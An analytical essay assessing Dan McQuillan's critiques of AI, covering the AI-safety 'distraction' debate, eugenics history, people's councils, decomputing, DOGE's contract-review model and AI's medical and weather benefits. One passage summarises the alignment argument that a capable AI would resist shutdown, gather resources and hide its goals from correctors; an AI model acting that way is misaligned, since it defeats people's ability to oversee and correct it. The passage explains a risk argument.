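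This is decent evidence of how a few headlines affect readers over the next few minutes. McQuillan's complaint is partly about institutions, where the trade-off is harsher because a survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

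The evidence on institutions is weaker and mixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that more attention to AI safety could leave less for AI ethics, or could increase total attention so that both gain. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with the safety side, cites a study by Grunewald of the months after two open letters warned about AI in spring 2023, when AI ethics seems to have gained attention and money. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, so the letters may have had little to do with those gains.

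On the other side, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellowship also placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The funding and the placement gave Open Philanthropy real influence, but they don't show that anyone harmed by a welfare algorithm lost out, because a funder with its interests might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets.

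McQuillan also calls the discourse a "smokescreen", and Müller and Spielkamp explain how companies might benefit from it. Extinction doesn't threaten this year's profits, so a company can fund research on it and look responsible while avoiding blame for present harms. This is plausible for some of the companies' own statements, but it fits badly with what politicians did next. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research. It is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from the bill. Phillips, writing for a left-wing readership, rejects the habit of dismissing such alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the industry. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, more bluntly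 calls AI denial "a problem of the left".

Critics still make the distraction argument after the break-ins. Moskovitz (2026) quotes one who told *Wired* that when a bridge collapses, people don't ask why it decided to, but who built it so badly. That is the right question about blame, and McQuillan would ask it too. But an inquiry into the collapse also has to find out how the bridge failed, and somebody has to do the same for AI models.

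### Galton, Pearson and general intelligence

In the 2025 essay, McQuillan also argues that the "general intelligence" in AGI comes from Victorian eugenics, from a time when scientists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were defending the racial supremacy behind the British Empire. He says that the idea of superior intelligence always implies inferior intelligence, and that people who rank others by intelligence end up ranking the value of their lives.

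Valerie Veatch's 110-minute documentary *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) makes a similar case, using archive film and interviews with more than 40 people, including McQuillan. According to Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary*, the film traces a line of descent from the eugenicists to company founders, "AI safety gurus" and billionaire funders. "The link to eugenics is not metaphorical", McQuillan said at a panel after the premiere.

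Much of the history is sound. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and Pearson later held a chair in the subject at University College London. Together they developed correlation and regression, which machine learning still relies on. Charles Spearman made the statistical case for a single general intelligence slightly later, in 1904, after noticing that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Eugenicists eagerly used the idea of general intelligence.

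This history doesn't determine whether a present-day argument about AI is sound. Epidemiologists, for example, use Pearson's correlation to document the effects of racism on health. The ancestry would matter if the case for existential risk implicitly relied on ranking people along one scale, but it doesn't seem to. Häggström's version requires only that machines be much better than humans at whatever helps in taking over the world. He describes intelligence as having many dimensions, and says that he is smarter than GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others. The case also includes the orthogonality thesis, which says that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The thesis therefore doesn't treat intelligence as a sign of good intentions, much less as the sign of worth that eugenicists took it to be.

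The comparison fits McQuillan's older targets, such as welfare offices that score claimants, much better.

He has stronger material on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the ChatGPT essay he says that for longtermists the vulnerability of millions "counts as nothing" beside a future "space-faring super race". An article he links to, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, gives the arithmetic. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that $10^{14}$ people are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, then saves on average

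$$10^{14} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{6}$$

lives. Present people do count in this sum, at the same rate as everyone else, but they are easily outnumbered. The article also quotes a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. That is a ranking of lives, by usefulness if not by birth, and it makes McQuillan's alarm easy to understand. A longtermist's reply, *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, calls it "farcical" to equate eugenics with transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans through technology. But it grants that some proposals for a safer future could worsen inequality.

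People can worry about extinction without being longtermists. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. *It’s the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. That may be far too high. Müller and Spielkamp fairly object that such numbers are personal judgements, unlike the frequencies we can observe in coin tosses. But estimates of the risk of nuclear war are also personal judgements, and governments still plan for that risk.

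### Silicon Valley and the far right

In June 2023 McQuillan wrote that "the real risk" is that governments in crisis will reach for AI as a populist fix, and that Silicon Valley will join forces with a far right that is growing almost everywhere. By January 2025 he could point to the technology investors who had backed Donald Trump's re-election, and to Peter Thiel, whom he associates with neoreaction, a movement that regards democracy as a failed system. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* he treats the second Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency as an example of the turn he had warned about. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes a related view in *Technofascism* (2026), where he finds "striking resemblances to historical fascist phenomena" in the forms of control and organisation that have come with digital technology.

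McQuillan's political forecast has proved much more accurate than his technical one. Its success is mainly evidence about an alliance, though, and doesn't show that machine learning itself pulls governments to the right. Elon Musk had power over American agencies because a president gave it to him, and the president could have given it to someone with no ties to AI.

Many safety researchers share McQuillan's worry about power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and a ruler with AI that does their work needs fewer people's consent. McQuillan fears the same thing on a smaller scale in welfare offices. Müller and Spielkamp note that MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who are usually on the other side of this dispute, include AI-enabled autocracies in their list of "grand challenges". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*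 (2022), which came from work at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, looks for ways existing AI could already be raising the risk of catastrophe. On that view, damage to democracy now is part of the existential problem.

McQuillan doesn't treat these people as allies. In 2025 he argued that the turn to AI safety contained "the seeds" of the industry's extreme right-wing ideas. Yet Thiel warns that world government could stifle innovation, while people who fear extinction often want international limits on AI. Silicon Valley contains both camps, and by treating them as one, McQuillan overlooks a dispute whose outcome affects him. A better objection would be that safety rules can concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies may train the largest models, those companies and the governments that license them gain power.

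### Other critics, and the argument he leaves alone

The critics closest to McQuillan want different things. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose earlier paper had described language models as "stochastic parrots", published a reply. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that they blamed the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Bender also ridiculed the letter's statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive", according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). McQuillan agrees with most of that diagnosis but expects little from regulators.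 Kate Crawford concentrates on AI's use of physical resources, a theme McQuillan has also taken up. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* uses her term "metabolic media" for an AI industry that consumes vast amounts of energy, minerals and fresh water.

AlgorithmWatch's position is the furthest from McQuillan's. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on AGI, because powerful systems already need governing. It wants assessments of how particular systems affect people's rights, and safeguards that would still be useful if the models became much stronger. This position has held up better through 2026 than McQuillan's because it never depended on the models being weak.

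McQuillan has mostly answered the public story about AI risk, as told through *Terminator* films, Hinton's warnings and the beliefs of company founders. In these essays he doesn't discuss alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely engage with the argument behind that research. The argument is that people can build machines far better than humans at the skills that matter for taking control, that they could do so fairly soon, and that without great care the machines' goals will differ from ours. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. If the system expects people to correct it, it also has a reason to hide its goal. Häggström admits that this is not a theorem.

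McQuillan rejects the first two premises on the evidence already described. He says almost nothing about the premise on goals, which is strange because it should appeal to him. Since 2016 he has warned about software that improves a single score regardless of what the score leaves out, and about institutions that stop questioning the results. He also remarks that human feedback leaves a model's earlier learning in place, which is a worry about alignment that safety researchers share.

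## From people's councils to decomputing, 2018 to 2026

When McQuillan proposed people's councils in 2018, he still hoped to keep machine learning and change who controlled it. He wrote that the methods weren't inherently bad, but he worried about the distance from which institutions used them. American drone operators sometimes kill people whose names they don't know because the targets' movements match a pattern, and he thought welfare offices and border agencies were starting to treat people similarly. In Australian immigration detention, for example, software gave each detainee a risk category, which determined who wore manacles to hospital appointments.

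A people's council is a face-to-face assembly of the people most affected by an AI system's decisions, in which everyone has an equal say. Councils working on the same subject, such as borders or schools, would send deputies to a regional council and could recall them. Members would challenge the system's decisions and settle questions that have no mathematical answer, such as which standard of fairness the system should meet.

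People's councils differ from consultation mainly in their power. An agency that consults people chooses the question and can ignore the answers, whereas a council could question a system's purpose or refuse the system. Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients was right to oppose Smart Check, but it could only advise. McQuillan also follows Arendt, who admired the workers' councils of the 1956 Hungarian revolution as places where people could begin something new.

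One of McQuillan's examples is closer to consultation. Users of mental health services set up patients' councils so that their accounts would count alongside those of psychiatrists. That was a real gain, but the psychiatrists kept their legal powers. He doesn't explain what would make an agency obey a council. Detainees in manacles can't strike or walk out, so they would need outside help, perhaps from a court or from staff who refused to manacle them.

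### Mutual aid, Lucas Aerospace and the Luddites

In his 2021 chapter, McQuillan adds mutual aid, in which people pool what they have and help each other directly, without an official deciding who deserves help. Wherever someone offers AI as a solution, he wants people to ask how they could share the risks and resources themselves. Some governments have tried to predict which parents will abuse their children. He would instead spend the money on reducing poverty and treating drug abuse, since both are strongly correlated with child abuse.

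This could well protect more children than a better prediction would. But a social worker with twenty reports still has to choose which family to visit first, and mutual aid provides no way to make that choice.

The chapter was still "seeking an alternative AI", and in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* McQuillan proposed an "alter-AI" based on a different idea of how people should live together. His favourite precedent is the Lucas Plan, which shop stewards at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace published in 1976. It proposed that the company make useful things instead of weapons, and included workers' ideas for heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney dialysis machines and hybrid vehicle engines. Management rejected the plan, though many of the ideas later became ordinary products.

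The plan is good evidence that workers can see uses for their skills that managers miss. It is less encouraging about workers' power, because the stewards lost despite having strong unions and a workforce the company needed. McQuillan's present-day example is the GKN axle factory in Florence, which its workers occupied when a hedge fund wanted to close it. He reports in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* that they have crowdfunded a switch to cargo bikes and solar panels.

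Assembly movements have rarely lasted. Hungary's Soviet-backed government crushed the workers' councils within months, and most of the Occupy assemblies of 2011 broke up after police cleared their camps. Long meetings also favour people with free time, which a single parent fighting a benefits office may not have. McQuillan could fairly reply that suppression doesn't show the assemblies governed badly. But he proposes councils as a defence against authoritarian governments, so they have to be able to survive suppression.

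McQuillan takes a test for technology from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The test is whether a technology is "hurtful to the common good". The Luddites often smashed only the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. On this reading, applying the test means judging machines case by case, as a council would.

### Why he turned to refusal

By September 2023 McQuillan was rejecting even AI designed for causes he supports. The design studio Superflux had imagined an agency that would use AI to make a river's health easier to understand and so help policymakers. HOLO's *AI Critic Dan McQuillan Rebuts Proposed Ecological AI* (2023) quotes his reply that rivers and communities don't need AI to speak for them, and that nobody can discuss sewage without mentioning privatisation and debt.

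Two months later he published an essay on AI as "algorithmic Thatcherism", after Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister who privatised much of British industry and weakened the unions in the 1980s. Belshaw's *A vector for deciding who is disposable* reproduces its main argument, that very few companies can afford to train a large language model, so a school or hospital that depends on one gives up some of its control to those companies. McQuillan calls this privatisation by the back door.

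Size seems to explain his change of mind better than any discovery about the mathematics. A neighbourhood group might train a small model on its own records, but it couldn't build ChatGPT. McQuillan says that ChatGPT has 175 billion adjustable values and that models like it take about $10^{26}$ calculations to train. These figures don't belong together. GPT-3, the 175-billion-value model from which the first ChatGPT descended, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a common rule of thumb allows six calculations per value per token:

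$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

That is about 300 times less than he says. Later models have needed far more than GPT-3 did, so his point about cost still holds. His point about control is weaker, because a hospital can now download a capable model and run it on its own computers, though it would still depend on somebody else to train the next one.

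In January 2025, McQuillan criticised the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Critch and Luke write in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* that the plan commits Britain to twenty times more computing capacity, a National Data Library and "AI Growth Zones" for data centres. McQuillan argues that AI lets ministers promise transformation without challenging powerful businesses. He expects that when services fail to improve, algorithms will pick out groups to blame, which would help the far right. He adds that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to the government, used ChatGPT to estimate how many public sector jobs AI could do.

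McQuillan is right that software won't mend a school roof. But he also cites data centres' 10 per cent share of the £63 billion promised at an investment summit, which was mostly private money that ministers couldn't have spent on teachers. The public instead gives up electricity, land and water to the data centres.

McQuillan notes that some of the regions to be developed under the plan had recently seen anti-immigrant violence. This is awkward for his own alternative, people's councils, because an open assembly in one of those towns might vote to shut a hostel for asylum seekers. He assumes that councils will start from solidarity, but if they do, it is the solidarity that makes them anti-fascist. A council without it could be as cruel as a welfare office, and the people it excluded might have no court to appeal to.

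Others on the left want to take control of AI. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) agree that Labour's approach risks strengthening monopolies, but they call for wider access, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public. A council could choose to pursue this kind of control, but McQuillan wants it to start by refusing new data centres for AI.

### DOGE and sovereign AI

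McQuillan compares the methods of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led, to "privilege escalation". Hackers use the term for gaining more access to a system than they should have. American agencies had centralised their records and trained staff to follow orders, so a few young men with the right passwords could quickly take over pay and personnel systems.

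His main example is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care for former soldiers. DOGE wanted to review the department's 76,000 contracts within 30 days and used a large language model to do it. It instructed the model to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel.

ProPublica, which obtained the code, confirmed the main points in June 2025 and found further faults. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes invented the value, listing contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these, so the damage that can be traced to the model is limited to a small fraction of the list. The engineer who wrote the tool told ProPublica that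 he would never recommend running his code and simply acting on its output.

People could have done the review that McQuillan calls "empirically impossible". At half an hour per contract, 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours, which about 160 people could complete in 30 eight-hour days. The department employs more than 400,000 people. DOGE chose a model over staff who understood the contracts and might have objected, which supports McQuillan's view that automation helps rulers get around reluctant officials.

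The case gives less support to his claim that machine learning leans to the right. The hostility to diversity programmes came from an instruction that a person typed in plain English, and somebody else could have told the same model to look for overcharging by drug companies. Salvaggio (2025) gives a better account in *A Fork in the Road*, describing AI as an excuse that lets powerful people act at a distance from those they affect.

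Many European governments responded to Trump by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control. McQuillan opposes this too, because a far-right party that won an election would inherit the centralised system. He also says Europe's far right supports technological sovereignty because it suits its nationalism. In *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, Beetham doubts that Britain's version is even sovereign, since looser planning rules would make it easier for American companies to build there.

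Far-right support for digital sovereignty doesn't count for much, because parties of most kinds support it. A European system would also solve one real problem, since an American president could cut off a foreign one. But it wouldn't protect citizens from their own government. The obvious way to do that is to keep tax, health and immigration records separate, with laws that are hard to change quickly. McQuillan notes that American agencies had kept data separate to prevent abuse, and that court orders seemed unable to undo DOGE's pooling of it. This suggests the separation has to be technical as well as legal.

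### What decomputing involves

By 2024, McQuillan was calling his programme "decomputing". In *Responsible AI means Decomputing* (2024), he first proposes reducing computing, especially in the "hyperscale" data centres that generative AI needs. These typically hold at least 5,000 servers and compete with their neighbours for electricity and water. He links this reduction to degrowth, the view that rich economies should deliberately use less energy and material and organise around needs.

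He wants people to block new data centres through their own assemblies, so that they challenge both the size of the infrastructure and the remoteness of the decision. The next element, which he calls deautomatisation, is for people to stop a process that runs by itself, whether software or officials keep it going, and decide again what they want. This continues his 2018 argument about councils. Finally, he wants them to build alternatives such as renewable energy cooperatives and networks of care. He calls this approach prefigurative, meaning that a movement should already work the way it wants society to work.

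McQuillan judges particular tools using the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter's version of Illich's idea of conviviality. Her matrix covers how a tool affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. It also covers who can make and use the tool, whether they can adapt and repair it, and whether what it consumes is in proportion to what it provides.

The Stratos Project in Utah is a good test. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes a plan for some 60 buildings on a 40,000-acre site in a rural valley. The site would draw an estimated 9 gigawatts, twice as much electricity as the state uses now. Running at that level all year, it would use about 79 terawatt-hours. If gas supplied all of it, at roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site would emit about 32 million tonnes a year. Solar power and batteries would emit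 far less but need much more land.

The project also looks poor when judged on relations between people. Large data centres need many builders but few permanent staff. McQuillan makes this complaint in *A Psychogeography of AI* (2025), a fictional tour in which a town hopes for thousands of jobs and gets about a hundred. The neighbours couldn't build or repair a data centre themselves, although millions of people elsewhere could use it.

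The answer to the question about proportion depends on what the computers do, so drug research and targeted advertising would deserve different answers. Vetter's questions also provide no way to weigh one answer against another. A hospital's MRI scanner does badly on repair too, because it needs specialist engineers and usually liquid helium, yet patients are glad to have it. The questions would help an assembly notice drawbacks that a developer prefers not to mention, but they can't justify refusing every AI data centre in advance.

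Decomputing therefore conflicts with the councils that are supposed to carry it out. If a council of patients examined an AI system and voted to keep it, McQuillan would have to accept the vote or explain why refusing the system should take priority over democracy.

### AI as a symptom

In 2026 McQuillan began to treat AI mainly as a sign of a political and economic breakdown. The title of his March talk refers to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote in prison that "morbid symptoms" appear in the interregnum when the old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. McQuillan asks why investors and governments put so much money into a technology that is "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims", and answers that it offers a false way out of the breakdown.

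The question is easy to answer for programming, where AI works and customers pay for it. It is a better question about public services, because it is strange for a government to buy chatbots for schools whose buildings are falling down. The government may be doing so partly because its other plans are weak.

In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) extends the diagnosis to race, gender and the human domination of nature. He describes the rush to build data centres as an expression of "an aggressive and misogynist technopolitics". This claim is hard to test, because a company that expected to profit from renting out computers would build the same data centres. His earlier claim about who gets the electricity and who goes without is easier to check, and a planning inquiry could use it.

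The September paper *Beyond AI* is more practical. McQuillan argues that people can reclaim essential infrastructure even while the wider system collapses. He draws on the theory of destituent power, which means disabling an order without founding another state in its place. This continues his interest in Benjamin's "pure means". He also draws on British cybernetics, the post-war study of how organisms, machines and organisations regulate themselves through feedback.

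Cybernetics could give McQuillan a serious argument for local control. Ross Ashby, one of its British founders, showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where a given response produces a different outcome for each disturbance, a regulator with 10 responses to 100 kinds of disturbance cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than 10. A ministry with a few standard forms has too few responses for the variety of people's lives, and a local group that knows those people has more. But software that draws finer distinctions also adds responses, so Ashby's law is not a decisive argument against AI.

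It also doesn't show how local groups would manage things that no locality can provide alone. A council could run a kitchen or a small solar scheme, but insulin needs factories, refrigerated transport and regulators who can recall a bad batch nationwide. Confederated councils might run all this, but they would need specialists, central records and rules that apply everywhere, and McQuillan wants to escape much of that. The nurses and teachers he wants also depend on taxes, and he doesn't say what would replace the revenue if degrowth shrank taxable activity.

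### The benefits given up

In June 2023 McQuillan wrote that AI's social benefits "are still speculative, but the harms have been empirically demonstrated". He was right about the harms, but his claim about the benefits now looks wrong, as hurricane forecasting shows. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the established physics-based models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center used it. More accurate forecasts give hospitals and others more time to evacuate, although they save lives only if people can leave.

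Medicine has produced good evidence too. In his attack on Labour's plan, McQuillan mocked the government for promoting AI in cancer detection. Within weeks, MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported that breast screening with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers than the standard method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, without significantly increasing false alarms. The benefit is no longer speculative, though finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die.

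McQuillan could accept all this and keep most of his politics. A person can lose their home because a model misjudged them, but a storm can't be harmed in this way, and in 2021 he had already allowed that ranking the faults in an engineering system seems harmless. Weather models are also small compared with the largest language models, so a limit on hyperscale data centres needn't end them. A general refusal of large infrastructure would be harder to reconcile with weather models, because they learn from decades of global weather records that national and international centres compile with satellites and supercomputers.

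Schneider opens his review of the book with a short story by Cadwell Turnbull about an AI on the island of St Thomas that helps people cope with climate change. Its users govern it democratically and can vote to change its settings when it misbehaves. A council that found such a system useful would have good reason to keep it, and McQuillan's principle that the people affected should decide is a better guide here than his refusal of AI.

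### Who has taken up the ideas

McQuillan's documented influence is mostly among writers, podcasters and academics. Marx (2025), in *Decomputing for a Better Future*, interviewed him for the technology podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. In *Abolish AI!!*, Utrata reports feeling "energized and excited" and ready to abolish AI after another interview with him. Although McQuillan expects little from the state, two British public research councils, the ESRC and AHRC, helped fund his work on the interregnum.

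Opposition to data centres is much larger. Disconnect's *Why I wrote Hyperscale* reports that opponents and officials blocked 75 major projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and describes campaigns in England, Australia and Canada. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes McQuillan calling decomputing "a logic for resisting datacentres", so he foresaw a struggle that has since grown quickly. But people who live beside a proposed site have their own reasons to object, and nothing in these accounts suggests they got the idea from him.

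Some of their successes also count against his advice. He calls it fruitless to ask existing authorities to follow the rules, but ordinary local politics worked at least temporarily in Hamilton, Ontario, where the city put a moratorium on data centre plans because so many residents objected.

A company that loses in Hamilton can build where opposition is weaker. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, consider the extreme case of data centres in orbit, which would have no neighbours to disturb. They argue that the movement needs reasons that go beyond direct local experience. McQuillan offers such reasons, since he would object to software that cuts off people's benefits no matter where it ran. Stopping that software would still require rules that apply where the claimants live, and at present only governments can make those.
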